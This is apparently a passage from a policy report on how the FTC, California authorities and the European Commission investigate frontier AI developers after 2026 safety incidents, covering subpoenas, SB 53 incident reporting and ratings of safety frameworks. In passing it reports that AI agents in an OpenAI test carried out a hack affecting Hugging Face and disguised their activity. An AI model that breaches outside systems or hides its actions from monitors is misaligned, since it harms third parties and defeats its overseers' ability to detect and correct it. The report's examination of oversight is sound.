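| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony that it demands | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| European Commission | Documents, staff interviews and the models themselves | Requests for information, with formal investigations in preparation |

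An internal review can see the most, but the company decides how widely to search and when to stop. Outside investigators can correct for this if the terms of their investigation are broad. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information, so METR could look for findings that nobody reported. But the agreement concerns four past incidents, whereas hospital surveyors visit whether or not anything has gone wrong.

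Ratings of safety frameworks cover more companies in less depth. Stelling and colleagues supported each of their 780 scores with quotations and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic, the current leader, scored 34%, and a developer that adopted the best practices found across all twelve companies would score 54%. But the ratings cover only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a developer that promised monthly drills and held none could outscore one that held them without mentioning them in its framework.

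California's SB 53 gives the state direct but limited information. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. Outsiders therefore can't use them to check whether a developer reported on time. The OpenAI hack, the largest incident so far, didn't trigger a report. Jonathan Snow of that office said at a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so he may not have known how the agents had disguised their activity.

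The state's attorney general used other powers to open a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoena OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November he sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also alleges that the company is a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case goes ahead, a court may examine how OpenAI monitored its tests, which the incident-reporting rules did not require it to disclose.

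*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government verifies it. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Snow's answer supports the second point. Other states may have the same gap, since New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

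The FTC can investigate a company without waiting for a report. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Curi (2026) broke the news in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News confirmed the subpoenas with the agency in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

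Because this is a consumer protection inquiry, a company's public promises are likely to matter. If a developer announced that its testers report every urgent finding within an hour, the agency could check that claim against the logs. Precise promises are therefore more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, which may prefer to publish something vague. A law that required every developer to publish the same measures would remove the advantage of being vague.

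The European Commission has the broadest powers on paper. It can demand documents, the first of three graduated powers described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and it can interview staff. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation can each bring a fine. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office and had launched a tool for whistleblowers. An employee can use the tool to reveal a finding that the company never logged.

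So far the Commission has relied heavily on what companies tell it. Its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the summer's incidents before publishing, according to a report carried by Euronext. The Commission then sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in August (Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), its first regulatory move under the AI Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin (2026)) reports that it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, while lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to their tests.

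Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the European Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations in the EU. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the AI Act's exemption for research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

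In every case, the authorities acted after the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. None of these authorities routinely collects a year of reporting times, as the Joint Commission's surveyors asked hospitals to provide in 2008. The European Commission or the FTC could ask a developer to list its urgent findings from the past 12 months, with the time of each step, and to explain how it searched for findings its staff had missed.
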